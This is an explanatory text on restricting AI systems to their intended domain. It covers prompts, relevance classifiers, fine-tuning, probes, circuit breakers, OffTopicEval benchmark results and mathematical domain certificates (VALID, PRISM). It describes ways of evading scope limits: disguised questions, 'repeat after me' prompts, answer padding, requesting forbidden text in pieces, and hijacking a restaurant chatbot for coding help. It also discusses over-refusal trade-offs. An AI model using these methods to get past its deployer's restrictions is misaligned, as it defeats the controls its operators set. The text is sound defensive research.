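Widening a system's domain can cause harm before it shows in the overall failure rate. Suppose a fleet has one serious failure per 100,000 trips, and its owner adds new conditions in which failures are ten times as common. If these make up 5% of a million trips, the owner should expect 14.5 failures instead of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. Counting the 50,000 new trips separately would show about five failures where the old rate predicts half of one. Change control, a rule that nobody alters the system or its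 domain without a recorded review, can require this separate count. It works best if the reviewers don't answer to whoever wants the extra trips.

Requiring re-approval puts the decision to extend the domain partly outside the company, as with Waymo's return to California's freeways. Similarly, under the AI Act, a high-risk system generally needs a new assessment if someone changes its intended purpose after the first one. Re-approval slows useful extensions too, and a regulator can only stop a change it hears about.

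A maker that declares a domain without enforcing it can keep customers who ignore the manual, then blame them after a crash. Courts can remove that advantage by holding the maker liable. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which a car on Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, and the company said it would appeal. If such verdicts stand, makers may find it cheaper to enforce the domain than to pay damages, though armies rarely face comparable damages.

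### When a refusal sends users elsewhere

Loosening some restrictions may also improve safety, because users whose requests are rejected still have a task to do and may pick a tool with fewer safeguards. For example, a hospital might approve an assistant that summarises only one type of medical record. If it rejects too many records, a doctor may paste them into a public chatbot.

Suppose the approved assistant makes errors on 1% of the records inside its domain, which are 80% of the total, and would make errors on 3% of the others. The public chatbot makes errors on 5% of those others. If the hospital allows the assistant to handle everything, the overall error rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 3% = 1.4%. If it enforces the domain and a share x of the rejected records goes to the chatbot, while doctors summarise the rest without error, the rate is

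0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × x × 5%.

If doctors send 60% of the rejected records to the chatbot, the restriction causes as many errors as it prevents. Above 60%, it causes more. The hospital might not notice, because its own assistant's error rate would stay at 1% and the other errors would happen on a system the hospital doesn't monitor.

The strength of this argument depends on what users do when they cannot use the system. If automatic steering had been unavailable on US-27A, the driver at Williston would most likely have steered by hand, and so would have had a reason to look at the road. A commander who cannot use an autonomous weapon may call off the attack, or may order an artillery barrage that kills more civilians. Where the likely substitute is worse, the designers can keep the domain as it is and offer a safer way to finish the task, such as passing the doctor's rejected records to a trained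 colleague.

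## Keeping a language model to one subject by instruction and training

The hospital's assistant can keep to its domain only if something recognises which requests belong there. Developers often leave that job to the language model itself. Researchers use the term "scoping" for making a general model answer only requests on its assigned subject or task.

### General models in narrow jobs

Even a narrow job needs general language understanding, as Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*. A small model trained only on an airline's bookings would probably handle messages poorly when passengers misspell words or change their minds mid-sentence. Firms therefore start from a general model, which can also write poems and explain physics.

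Users notice. In March 2026 developers discovered that Pepper, which takes orders for the restaurant chain Chipotle, would answer coding questions too, according to Wright (2026), in *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* One developer turned it into a coding assistant and showed others how to do the same with other companies' bots. (Pepper runs on a conversation system called Amelia, not on ChatGPT.)

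Free coding help mostly costs the company money, but other off-subject answers can cause legal trouble. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of a clinical research platform whose assistant should only explain how to use the software. If a user asks it to recommend a treatment, the answer may break regulations even if it is medically correct.

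Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse a few kinds of request and answer the rest. Scoping reverses the proportions. If Q is the set of all possible requests and D is the small part of it that the assistant should handle, the model has to

- give a useful answer to every request in D, and
- refuse every request in Q that is not in D.

Developers know what the assistant is for, so they can collect a representative sample of D, but they can't collect one of everything outside D, which includes tax law, chess openings and subjects the developers have never heard of.

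### Instructions, filters and training

The simplest method is a system prompt, which is text that the developer puts before every conversation. In Yunis and colleagues' experiments, the prompt contains a list of permitted tasks and an instruction to respond to anything else with "I cannot answer that." A prompt takes little effort to write or change, but a user may add text that confuses the model.

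A relevance classifier is a separate, smaller model that checks whether each request is on-topic before the assistant answers. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, built two without any data from real users. They defined "off-topic" as irrelevant to the subject in the system prompt and listed awkward cases, such as very short requests. Then they had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of a system prompt and a user's request, half of them off-topic, and trained the classifiers on some of these pairs to estimate the probability that a request is off-topic. Developers choose the probability above which the assistant refuses. Lowering it blocks more off-topic requests but also causes the assistant to refuse more on-topic ones.

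On 17,201 new pairs, the better classifier caught 99% of off-topic requests, and 99% of its refusals were correct. GPT-4o with only a prompt caught 97%, and 94% of its refusals were correct. Half of the test requests were off-topic. Real users probably go off-topic much less often, which would make this difference matter more. The figures imply that the classifier wrongly refused about 1% of valid requests and the prompted model about 6%. If only 2% of real requests were off-topic, about a third of the classifier's refusals would be mistakes, compared with about three-quarters of the prompted model's.

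The same model also wrote both the classifier's training data and its test requests, which gave the classifier an advantage. When Chua and colleagues gave it harmful requests from three outside collections, each paired with an unrelated system prompt, it caught between 74% and 83%.

The other methods use the model's own internal values or change the model:

- In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on permitted requests with good answers and on off-task requests with a fixed refusal.
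- In preference training, they show it two responses to each request, an answer and a refusal, and train it to prefer the right one. Yunis and colleagues used a version called direct preference optimisation.
- A probe leaves the model unchanged. It averages the model's internal values at each layer, joins the averages into one long list and feeds the list to a small network that decides whether to accept the request. The model answers only if the probe accepts.
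- Circuit breakers, which researchers first developed to block dangerous requests, disrupt the model's internal values on off-task requests.

Circuit breakers need a little more explanation. Let r be the model's internal values for a request before training and r′ the values afterwards. For permitted requests, training minimises ‖r − r′‖², the squared distance between the two, so that the model works as before. For off-task requests, it minimises

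max(0, cos(r, r′)),

where the cosine is 1 if r and r′ point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Once they are at right angles, the model can no longer produce a sensible answer. In one of Yunis and colleagues' examples, it responded to a request for a letter with "words" and "TV" over and over. This prevents an off-task answer, but it is a poor fallback for a user who needs to know where else to ask.

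### Why the rejected examples matter

Yunis and colleagues compared all of these methods except the separate classifier on three families of small open models: Mistral, Llama and IBM's Granite. Most of the tasks came from a public collection, and they included judging the sentiment of a review, summarising news and working out the result of a simple program. Prompting alone was inadequate across the families, and how well the other methods worked varied from model to model.

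The most revealing experiment used only Mistral-7B. The permitted tasks were analysing sentiment, detecting toxic language, summarising, completing texts, writing stories and continuing dialogues. The only off-task examples in training were mathematics and programming. The researchers also tested the model on question answering and general requests such as recipes, two kinds of off-task request that it had not seen in training.

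| Method | Permitted requests rejected | Maths and programming rejected | Unfamiliar off-task requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Fine-tuning worked very well on the kinds of requests covered in training, but worse than the prompt alone on unfamiliar ones. A likely explanation is that the training examples fit both "refuse maths and code" and "refuse everything that isn't on the list", and the model learned something closer to the first rule. The image classifier that failed to reject hamsters had the same problem.

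The probe caught the most disallowed requests, but it also rejected nearly one in five valid requests. Fine-tuning also improved answers to permitted requests, raising the average score from 0.25 to 0.46, whereas circuit breakers left it at 0.25. Results for unfamiliar requests varied widely around their averages (plus or minus 23 points for circuit breakers).

When the researchers swapped the permitted and rejected tasks, the model had six kinds of off-task example to learn from instead of two. Fine-tuning then rejected 52% of unfamiliar requests and circuit breakers rejected 96%. The permitted tasks had changed too, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of variety. In an experiment that isolated it better, the researchers kept the number of rejected examples at 2,048 while spreading them over more kinds of task. Fine-tuning improved greatly with variety, and circuit breakers did relatively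 better when variety was low.

Yunis and colleagues suspect that circuit breakers lose their advantage because it is harder to push many kinds of request off course at once. Circuit breakers are also hard to tune, since slightly longer or shorter training can change the results a lot. The researchers recommend fine-tuning or a probe unless varied examples are hard to get. That seems sensible for most firms, which can easily generate off-subject requests with a language model, although nobody can be sure the requests are varied enough.

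In the longer version of the study, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) also report that most methods can work with as few as 128 examples, and that developers can restrict a model to a task as narrow as summarising news. Including similar tasks, such as other kinds of summary, among the rejected examples helps with such narrow restrictions. But when people deliberately try to get around the restriction, "none of these methods are even close to perfect".

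### Checks on the model's internal values

Later probes make the trade between refusing too much and too little more explicit. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, first find the layer of a model at which permitted and forbidden requests are easiest to separate, and train a simple scoring rule on its values. They then set the threshold using M permitted requests that they had held back. If future permitted requests resemble those, the chance of wrongly refusing one is at most

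ε + 1/(M + 1),

where ε is a rate the developers choose. With ε at 5% and 999 held-back requests, the limit is 5.1%.

This is a guarantee about false alarms only. It puts no limit on missed exits, the forbidden requests that get through, and these depend on how close the two sets are. With an old model, Llama 2, the rule separated banking requests from other subjects almost perfectly. When it had to separate 38 permitted kinds of banking request from 39 forbidden ones, catching 95% of the forbidden requests meant refusing 18% of the permitted ones. (A standard monitor on the model's last layer would have refused 83%.)

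*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) describes a method that needs no rejected examples. It breaks a model's internal values into recurring patterns and records which patterns follow one another from layer to layer on permitted text. A request that produces unusual sequences counts as off-subject. The method worked well on broad subjects but did much worse with the smaller of two models on a set of 150 narrow types of request, many of which produce almost the same patterns.

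Developers can also steer a model by adding a fixed adjustment to its internal values while it runs. *Steering to Say No* (2026) tested this on models that handle pictures as well as text. In 41 of 48 settings, steering made the models refuse more off-subject requests than fine-tuning did. Prompting produced almost no such refusals in some settings.

### Plain and disguised questions

Many firms will still rely on a prompt, because it needs no training data. *OffTopicEval* measures how well such prompts work. The researchers wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, such as one that books medical appointments. Each prompt lists what the assistant may and must not do, warns it about attempts to override the rules, and includes sample refusals. They tested 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and six closed ones.

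Each assistant received 50 questions on its own subject and 3,351 exam questions on other subjects, from anatomy to international law. The researchers also had a language model reword every exam question to resemble those the assistant would normally handle, while keeping the question's meaning. They repeated the tests of the open models in Chinese and Hindi.

In *OffTopicEval*, three of the larger open models, Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B, let through an average of 12.24% of plain off-subject questions and about 83% of disguised ones. The paper reports the second figure as 70.72%, but its separate results show that 70.72 is the number of percentage points by which refusals fell, from 87.76% to 17.04%.

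The overall score combines three rates. For Qwen-3 235B in English, these are 99.05% of valid questions accepted, 99.32% of plain off-subject questions refused and 28.70% of disguised ones refused. The two refusal rates average

(99.32 + 28.70) / 2 = 64.01.

The score is the harmonic mean of this and the acceptance rate:

2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01) = 77.77.

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of two numbers, so a model can't score well by accepting or refusing everything. The table gives some of the English results.

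| Model | Valid questions accepted | Plain off-subject refused | Disguised off-subject refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (closed) | 99.81% | 95.14% | 95.24% | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 94.76% | 99.90% | 99.19% | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 99.05% | 98.38% | 63.35% | 89.04 |
| Mistral 24B (open) | 73.14% | 99.91% | 76.44% | 79.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (closed) | 96.67% | 98.86% | 37.32% | 79.90 |
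| Qwen-3 235B (open) | 99.05% | 99.32% | 28.70% | 77.77 |
| GPT-4o mini (closed) | 64.76% | 97.62% | 92.68% | 77.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (closed) | 99.90% | 7.90% | 77.96% | 60.05 |
| Llama-3.3 70B (open) | 99.62% | 69.73% | 4.21% | 53.93 |

Mistral 24B and Qwen-3 235B have similar scores, but out of 1,000 valid questions, Mistral would refuse about 269 and Qwen about 10. A company whose customers rarely disguise their questions would be better off with Qwen, despite its lower score. The score gives disguised questions equal weight, which suits a system that people have a reason to attack.

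The two best closed models nearly solve the test. But the researchers found another way to reword a question that got leading closed models to give an off-subject coding answer, and they withheld the details.

### Repeating the instructions

Longer prompts help up to a point. Qwen-3 30B refused 30% of plain off-subject questions when given only the first of its eight paragraphs of instructions, and 82% when given all eight. Llama-3.3 70B peaked at 85% with six paragraphs and fell to 71% with eight.

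*OffTopicEval* also tests two short reminders added after the user's question. One tells the model to set the question aside, go back to its system prompt and then respond. The other tells it to restate the question in its simplest form before answering, which removes much of the disguise from an off-topic question. The first reminder raised Llama-3.3 70B's score from 53.92 to 94.99, and the model still accepted 98% of valid questions. GPT-5 gained about three points from either reminder.

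With other models, the first reminder mostly increased refusals of every kind, including refusals of valid questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate for disguised questions rose from 37% to 94%, but its acceptance rate for valid questions fell from 97% to 57%, and its score fell from 79.90 to 71.44. Gemma-3 27B accepted only 37% of valid questions with the reminder. A firm therefore has to test a reminder on its own model and its own valid requests before using it.

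Fine-tuning made performance worse. The researchers trained two models on 2,000 questions, half of them off-subject, for ten assistants, and the score of Qwen-3 4B fell from 50.92 to 8.89. Yunis and colleagues, whose findings seem to contradict this, trained each model for one fixed set of tasks. A model that serves ten assistants must learn to compare each question with whatever instructions it has been given, which is harder than learning one list of tasks.

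### Newer models

Yunis and colleagues and *OffTopicEval* tested only models from 2025 or earlier. The strong results of the best closed models suggest that their successors may do better still, but tests of related abilities in 2026 models are less reassuring. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) includes simulated customer-service conversations in which a written rule decides whether the assistant should approve or refuse a request. When a refused customer could be passed on to someone else, GPT-6 Astra completed 74% of the conversations correctly and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 80%, compared with 89% for the older GPT-5.5. These requests are all on the assistant's subject, so the figures measure rule-following rather than staying on subject, but they show that a newer model isn't automatically better at keeping to a company's restrictions. For agents, which act as well as answer, *ScopeBench* (2026)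 estimates that models kept to a stated boundary in 34% to 87% of runs.

### Whether a harmless answer shows lost control

*OffTopicEval* makes the strong claim that an assistant has "fundamentally lost control" if it answers a forbidden but harmless question, and that this failure suggests its other safeguards may not work either. If so, an off-topic question about fractions would be a simple test for much more serious problems.

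The results only partly support this. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 92% of the plain off-subject questions, which on this view means it had almost no control, yet it refused 78% of the disguised ones. It may have treated plain questions as harmless and disguised ones as suspicious. Qwen-3 235B did the opposite, refusing nearly every plain question and answering most of the disguised ones. If performance on plain questions doesn't predict performance on the same questions in disguise, it probably doesn't predict whether an assistant will reveal a customer's private data either. The benchmark doesn't test for such leaks, because all its off-subject questions come from exams.

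An experiment with a human resources assistant gives better evidence that control can weaken within a conversation. The researchers first asked each model a disguised off-subject question that it was likely to answer, then continued the conversation. After answering it, Llama-3.3 70B refused 53% of plain off-subject questions, down from 99.6%, and 3% of disguised ones, down from 69%. But Gemma-3 27B and Mistral 24B still refused nearly all the plain questions. Llama may simply have been following the example of its earlier answer, in which case starting a new conversation would undo the effect.

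A model that answers an off-subject question has failed to decline it, and the company's test results don't cover the answer, even if it is correct.

To show what loss of control can lead to, *OffTopicEval* cites a case in which Air Canada had to honour an offer its chatbot had made to a customer. The offer concerned the airline's own fares, so even a perfectly scoped assistant would have accepted the question and could have given the same wrong answer.

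## Mathematical bounds on off-subject answers from a language model

Tests can show that prompts, filters and training keep a language model on its subject, but a user may find a wording that nobody tested. A health chatbot might refuse to help with tax fraud, then comply when the user adds a string of odd symbols to the same request. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proposes domain certification, which puts a mathematical limit on how probable each off-subject answer can be. Proofs about small networks cover inputs within fixed ranges, but nobody can define useful ranges that cover all possible prompts. Domain certification instead uses a bound that is the same for every prompt a user could type.

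### Certificates for single answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probability L(y|x) that a model L answers prompt x with the exact text y is the product of the probabilities of y's tokens. If y has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, then L(y|x) is 10^-20.

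Developers first divide all possible answers into on-subject texts, forbidden texts and a harmless remainder, such as "The sky is blue" repeated several times. Emde and colleagues suggest deciding whether to forbid an off-subject text by asking whether anyone would try to obtain it and whether it could do harm. Instructions for tax fraud meet both criteria. A love poem is harmless, but a company may still forbid it because many users would ask for one at the company's expense.

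There are two kinds of certificate. An atomic certificate concerns one text. A system M has one for the text y if, for every prompt x,

M(y|x) ≤ ε_y.

A domain certificate uses a single number for all the forbidden texts. For every prompt x and every forbidden text y,

M(y|x) ≤ ε.

For an ordinary language model, the only known certificate bounds the probability of an off-subject answer at ε = 1, which rules nothing out. A prompt such as "Repeat after me" might make the model produce almost any text.

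### Checking answers against a small guide model

To get a useful certificate, Emde and colleagues pair the large model L with a guide G, a much smaller language model that they train from scratch on texts about the subject. G(y) is the probability that the guide would write y without any prompt. Their algorithm, VALID, works as follows:

1. L writes an answer y to the prompt x.
2. The system counts the answer's tokens, N, and calculates log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)).
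3. If the result is at most k × N, the system returns the answer. The developers choose k.
4. Otherwise the system discards the answer and L tries again. After T failed attempts, the system abstains.

An on-subject answer tends to be fairly probable under both models. An off-subject answer may be just as probable under L but is far less probable under the guide, so the ratio is large. The limit grows with N because every token adds to the logarithm.

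The bound follows in a few lines. Suppose the system makes only one attempt. For a given prompt and answer, the check always gives the same result. If it rejects y, the system returns y with probability 0. If it accepts y, the system returns y with probability L(y|x), and accepting y means that

L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y).

Either way, the probability of returning y is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). Each further attempt can add no more than the same amount, so with T attempts

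M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so an attacker can't raise the limit by changing the prompt. The proof also requires no assumptions about how L works internally.

Under VALID, a prompt that makes a forbidden answer more probable also makes it more likely to fail the check, because the higher probability increases the ratio. This works against attackers, who normally look for such prompts. Emde and colleagues give the example of "The cow drinks milk". If the system rejects this sentence as an answer to "What does a cow drink?", it will also reject it when the user tells the model to repeat it, because the model is then more likely to write it. To get the sentence accepted, an attacker would need a prompt that makes it less probable.

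### A 20-token example

Emde and colleagues illustrate the check with a large model that gives every token a probability of 0.1, and a guide that gives each on-subject token 0.05 and each off-subject token 0.01. The table applies these figures to 20-token answers, with k = 3 and a single attempt.

| | On-subject answer | Off-subject answer |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, per token | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Guide, per token | 0.05 | 0.01 |
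| Ratio per token | 2 | 10 |
| Log₂ of the ratio per token | 1 | 3.32 |
| Result with k = 3 | Accept | Reject |
| Bound for any prompt | 2^60 × 0.05^20 ≈ 1.1 × 10^-8 | 2^60 × 0.01^20 ≈ 1.2 × 10^-22 |

The bound on the on-subject answer does no harm, since the large model would write that exact text only once in 10^20 attempts anyway.

The system never returns the off-subject answer to this prompt, so the bound matters for other prompts. An attacker's best option is a prompt that lowers the answer's probability under the large model to 0.08 per token, where the ratio is 8 and its base-2 logarithm is exactly 3. The answer then passes, but the model writes it only about once in 10^22 attempts.

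### One forbidden text and all of them

The probability of 10^-22 is so small largely because it applies to one exact wording. Even without VALID, the large model in the example would write that wording with a probability of only 10^-20. The company wants to know how likely its chatbot is to explain tax fraud in any of the vast number of possible wordings.

Adding up the bounds for all forbidden texts of 20 tokens gives

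P(any forbidden answer of 20 tokens) ≤ 2^60 × T × G(F),

where G(F) is the guide's total probability of writing any of those texts. Since 2^60 is about 1.15 × 10^18, this says nothing unless G(F) is below roughly one in 10^18. Nobody could establish that by sampling. By the rule of three, it would take more than three billion billion samples from the guide without a single forbidden text.

This gap can matter in practice. Suppose an attack leads the large model to choose at each step among 13 equally likely tokens, and every text it can produce is forbidden. As before, the guide gives each token a probability of 0.01. The ratio is then 7.7 per token and its logarithm is 2.94, so the check accepts every one of these texts. Each text has a probability of about 5 × 10^-23, well within its bound, yet the system gives a forbidden answer every time. The example is artificial, but language models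 do vary their wording.

Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot bound the total probability of off-subject texts, because there are too many and nobody can describe the set precisely. Their domain certificate therefore bounds the probability of the worst single text, and they estimate this bound from a finite collection of off-subject texts. A certificate of 10^-5 means that no text in the collection has a bound above 10^-5. The theorem also gives a bound for every text outside the collection, but that bound may be higher.

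Emde and colleagues suggest that a system receiving 10 requests per second needs a certificate of about 10^-9 if its owner can tolerate one forbidden answer from the collection per year. The system would receive about 315 million requests in a year, so this certificate is strict enough for a collection of one text. With 1,000 texts, each at the limit, it would allow an average of up to 315 forbidden answers a year.

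VALID adapts a method for preventing models from reproducing copyrighted work. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023), by Vyas, Kakade and Barak, limits the total probability of any set of outputs to about 2^k times the probability that a safe model assigns to the same set, plus a small error term. In that bound, k measures how far the model departs from the safe one over a whole answer. VALID multiplies k by the answer's length in tokens, so with k = 3 the factor grows from 2^60 for a 20-token answer to 2^300 for a 100-token answer.

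Attackers can also use more than one prompt. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) points out that the copyright guarantee covers only a single prompt. VALID has the same problem if a user asks for a forbidden text in pieces. In the 20-token example, the bound for a five-token piece is 2^15 × 0.01^5, or about 3.3 × 10^-6. An attacker who could reach that bound would need about 305,000 tries for each of the four pieces, or 1.2 million in all, compared with about 10^22 for the whole text at once.

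### What the certificate costs

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, news about computer science, and medical questions. For the medical test, they used Llama-3-8B as the large model and trained a guide with 184 million parameters on about 200,000 questions and answers from PubMedQA, a collection based on biomedical research. The forbidden texts were answers to general-knowledge questions.

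When k was set so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of valid answers, 95% of the off-subject texts had bounds below 10^-10. Long texts are improbable under any model, so comparing the bounds with the unrestricted model's probabilities is more informative. For the median off-subject text in the medical test, the bound was about 10^24 times lower than the text's probability under Llama after an ordinary prompt.

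Tighter certificates require a lower k, which makes the system reject more good answers. Without a certificate, the model answered 73.4% of PubMedQA's test questions correctly. The score fell to 66.7% with a certificate of 10^-5 and to 47.7% with one of 10^-10. At the tighter level, the system therefore lost about a third of its correct answers. (To count as correct, the model had to choose the right option from yes, no and maybe, and the check had to accept the collection's own written answer.)

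The results were much worse on medical and related questions from MMLU, a general exam-style test. The score was 37.1% at a certificate of 1, which guarantees nothing, and 14.1% at 10^-10. Emde and colleagues found that the guide gave some of these answers almost as low a probability as off-subject ones, and they expect training it on similar questions would help. In effect, VALID restricts the model to text that resembles the guide's training texts, which may cover a much narrower domain than medicine.

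Allowing five attempts instead of one cut wrongful refusals by roughly half at most settings of k, while making the bound only five times looser. If every attempt had an independent 15% chance of rejection, five attempts would have cut refusals to fewer than one in 10,000, so some questions evidently lead to rejected answers nearly every time.

The small model has learned little outside its subject, but using it by itself may produce more invalid answers within that subject. When Emde and colleagues tested models on an artificial task, sorting strings of characters, a small model trained only on that task produced valid results 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the general model.

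### On the subject but wrong

The prompt can't influence the guide, which is a strength, but this also means that the guide evaluates every answer out of context. Emde and colleagues describe a tax-advice chatbot that correctly answers "Once a year" when a user asks how often a tax report is due. If another user asks how often to shower, the same answer may pass the check again, even though it is now off-subject and bad advice.

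One remedy is to train the large model to restate the question in its answer. A guide trained on tax would assign a low probability to "You should shower once a year." Giving the guide the prompt would be more direct but would expose the guide to attack. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) extends a related guarantee to cases where the safe comparison depends on the prompt, though one of its bounds on leaked information doesn't carry over to those cases and needs a different measure.

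Attackers may also try to pad the answer. Emde and colleagues imagine a user who tells the model to repeat a string and then explain how to build a bomb. If the guide assigns the string a high probability, the string offsets the improbable text that follows, because the check uses only the total for the whole answer. In the 20-token example, adding four on-subject tokens to the off-subject answer would be enough to pass the check. The logarithm of the ratio would be 4 × 1 + 20 × 3.32 = 70.4, below the limit of 72 for 24 tokens. The margin in that example is narrow, so padding should be harder against a good guide, especially since the attacker sees only whether an answer came back.

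An answer can stay on the subject and still be wrong. "Take one tablet a day" and "Take ten tablets a day" are both medical advice, and a small guide model may assign them about the same probability. Emde and colleagues say the guide often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so VALID probably can't align a model and can only "shush" it.

### Guides that start from a pretrained model

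A guide trained from scratch on one subject learns little about language in general. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, start from Llama-3.2-1B, a small model already trained on a wide range of text. Because this model also assigns high probability to off-subject text, they train it further on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 answers on other subjects. They call the approach PRISM and compare four ways of training the guide.

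The simplest, PRISM-GA, keeps the guide as a language model. Training minimises

average log G(off-subject answers) − average log G(medical answers),

which makes medical answers more probable and the others less so. Two further versions, PRISM-NPO and PRISM-DPO, also keep the guide as a language model but limit how far training can move it from its starting point. PRISM-BC turns the guide into a classifier that gives each answer a single score for how medical it looks.

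PRISM-GA and PRISM-BC recognised off-subject answers better than VALID did, including answers from two collections of real chatbot conversations that Zhang and colleagues had kept out of training. On one of these collections, VALID had to refuse more than half of valid medical answers to reach any certificate below 1. Zhang and colleagues also disguised 100 maths questions as medical stories. VALID rejected 86% of the disguised answers and 17% of valid medical ones, while PRISM-BC rejected all of the disguised answers and no valid medical ones. But some of the questions were dosage calculations, which a nurse might well consider medical.

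A harder test used false medical explanations that a language model wrote to sound convincing. The AUROC was 0.80 for VALID, 0.84 for Llama-3.2-1B without further training, 0.84 for PRISM-GA and 0.92 for PRISM-BC. PRISM-BC therefore detected some answers that were on the subject but wrong, although it may partly have been responding to the writing style of the model that wrote them.

The table gives PubMedQA scores with and without certificates.

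| Guide | No certificate | 10^-5 | 10^-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID, tested by Emde and colleagues | 73.4% | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| VALID, tested by Zhang and colleagues | 72.5% | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM-GA | 72.5% | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM-NPO | 72.5% | 32.3% | 14.3% |
| PRISM-DPO | 72.5% | 28.5% | 13.2% |
| PRISM-BC | 72.5% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

The two rows for VALID differ greatly, even though Zhang and colleagues used the guide that Emde and colleagues released. This may be because a certificate depends on the worst text in the chosen collection, and Zhang and colleagues drew their off-subject texts from more varied sources. If so, a certificate of 10^-5 means little without a description of the texts used to compute it.

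### Whether the classifier keeps the guarantee

PRISM-BC appears to provide a much tighter certificate with almost no downside. However, Zhang and colleagues offer no separate proof for it and don't explain how the classifier's score enters the ratio. A raw classifier score can be negative, which would make the logarithm in VALID's check undefined.

Suppose they convert the score to a positive number, s(y), that depends only on the answer. The proof of the single-text bound never uses the fact that G(y) is a probability, so it still works, and

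M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × s(y).

However, the bound on the total is much less meaningful for a classifier. A language model's probabilities add up to 1 over all possible texts, so a guide that puts most of its probability on medical texts has little left for anything else. Classifier scores have no fixed total. If a classifier gave each of 10^22 forbidden texts a score of one in a million, the scores would add up to 10^16.

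A bound on the probability of each single text can, by itself, do little to prevent off-subject answers. For example, a system could combine a useless classifier that gives every text a score of 1 with a check that accepts an answer only if the large model's probability of writing it is at most 10^-10. With one attempt, this system has a domain certificate of 10^-10 for every forbidden text. But a 20-token answer with a probability of 0.1 per token has a total probability of 10^-20, so it passes whether it is about medicine or tax fraud. This may partly explain why PRISM-BC's score stays at 72.4% as the certificate tightens.

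PRISM-BC's classifier caught nearly all the off-subject answers in most of the tests. But as with any other relevance classifier, the evidence that it keeps a model on its subject comes from testing. PRISM-GA's guide is still a language model, so both the single-text bound and the bound on the total apply to it unchanged. A company that wants those bounds would have to accept PRISM-GA's lower scores of 65.5% and 45.1%.

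## Why domain limits are harder for general-purpose models

*OffTopicEval* and VALID rely on texts that researchers had already sorted into on-subject and off-subject. A company that restricts a general-purpose model to medicine has to draw that line itself, before users have written their requests. All five premises hold fairly well for a model that inspects welds, but each is harder to satisfy for a model that accepts any text.

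### Where a subject ends

The weld inspector's domain has measurable limits of 30 degrees of rotation and 5 millimetres of displacement, but there is no comparable way to measure how medical a question is. People might ask a health assistant about a dog's painkillers, the wording of a sick note or whether a gym membership would help their back. A developer can decide whether each of these belongs in the domain, but users will keep asking new borderline questions.

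The people who know where the limits lie have often never written them down. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering*, give the example of teachers, who mark partly by published guidelines and partly by their own sense of what shows that a pupil understands a concept. Someone has to get teachers to put that sense into words before a machine can apply it. Written rules may need work too. When staff at an audit office used a model with their existing assessment criteria, they found inconsistencies and had to refine the criteria.

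Developers can define a domain by task instead of by subject, listing permitted tasks such as changing a seat or cancelling a booking and excluding everything else. This works for a narrow product, but much of a general model's value lies in tasks that nobody listed. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 kinds of request, and the most common kind is twice as frequent as the second, three times as frequent as the third, and so on. Listing the 100 most common kinds would cover 53% of requests, and listing 1,000 would cover 76%. The remaining quarter would be rare requests, for which users are least likely to have another tool.

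Benchmarks for agents show the same divide between narrow and general systems. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* reviews 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents. Of these, 49 gave the agent no requirements, and 19 gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the term. Verifiable rules that applied across tasks appeared in five of the 25 benchmarks for domain-specific agents and in none of the 55 for general-purpose agents. Most of the domain-specific benchmarks lacked such rules, so a narrow task makes it possible to write a specification but doesn't ensure that anyone will. Benchmarks reflect researchers' interests, so companies may have better rules that they haven't published.

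### The same sentence inside and outside

"Is it safe to mix these two?" is a medical question in a conversation about pills and a decorating question in a conversation about paint. A test of the sentence alone can't distinguish these meanings, so a domain check has to interpret the whole conversation. That takes another language model, and the check is then no longer simple or independent in the way the second premise requires.

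People also struggle to draw these lines consistently. The guardrail researchers tried to work out the rules behind a benchmark for a sales assistant. One task expected the assistant to refuse the question "Considering recent discussions, should this lead be considered qualified?" because answering would breach privacy. Another expected an answer to an almost identical question that began "After assessing recent discussions". No single rule fitted both. This may be a labelling mistake, but an engineer who had to build a check from those examples still couldn't satisfy both.

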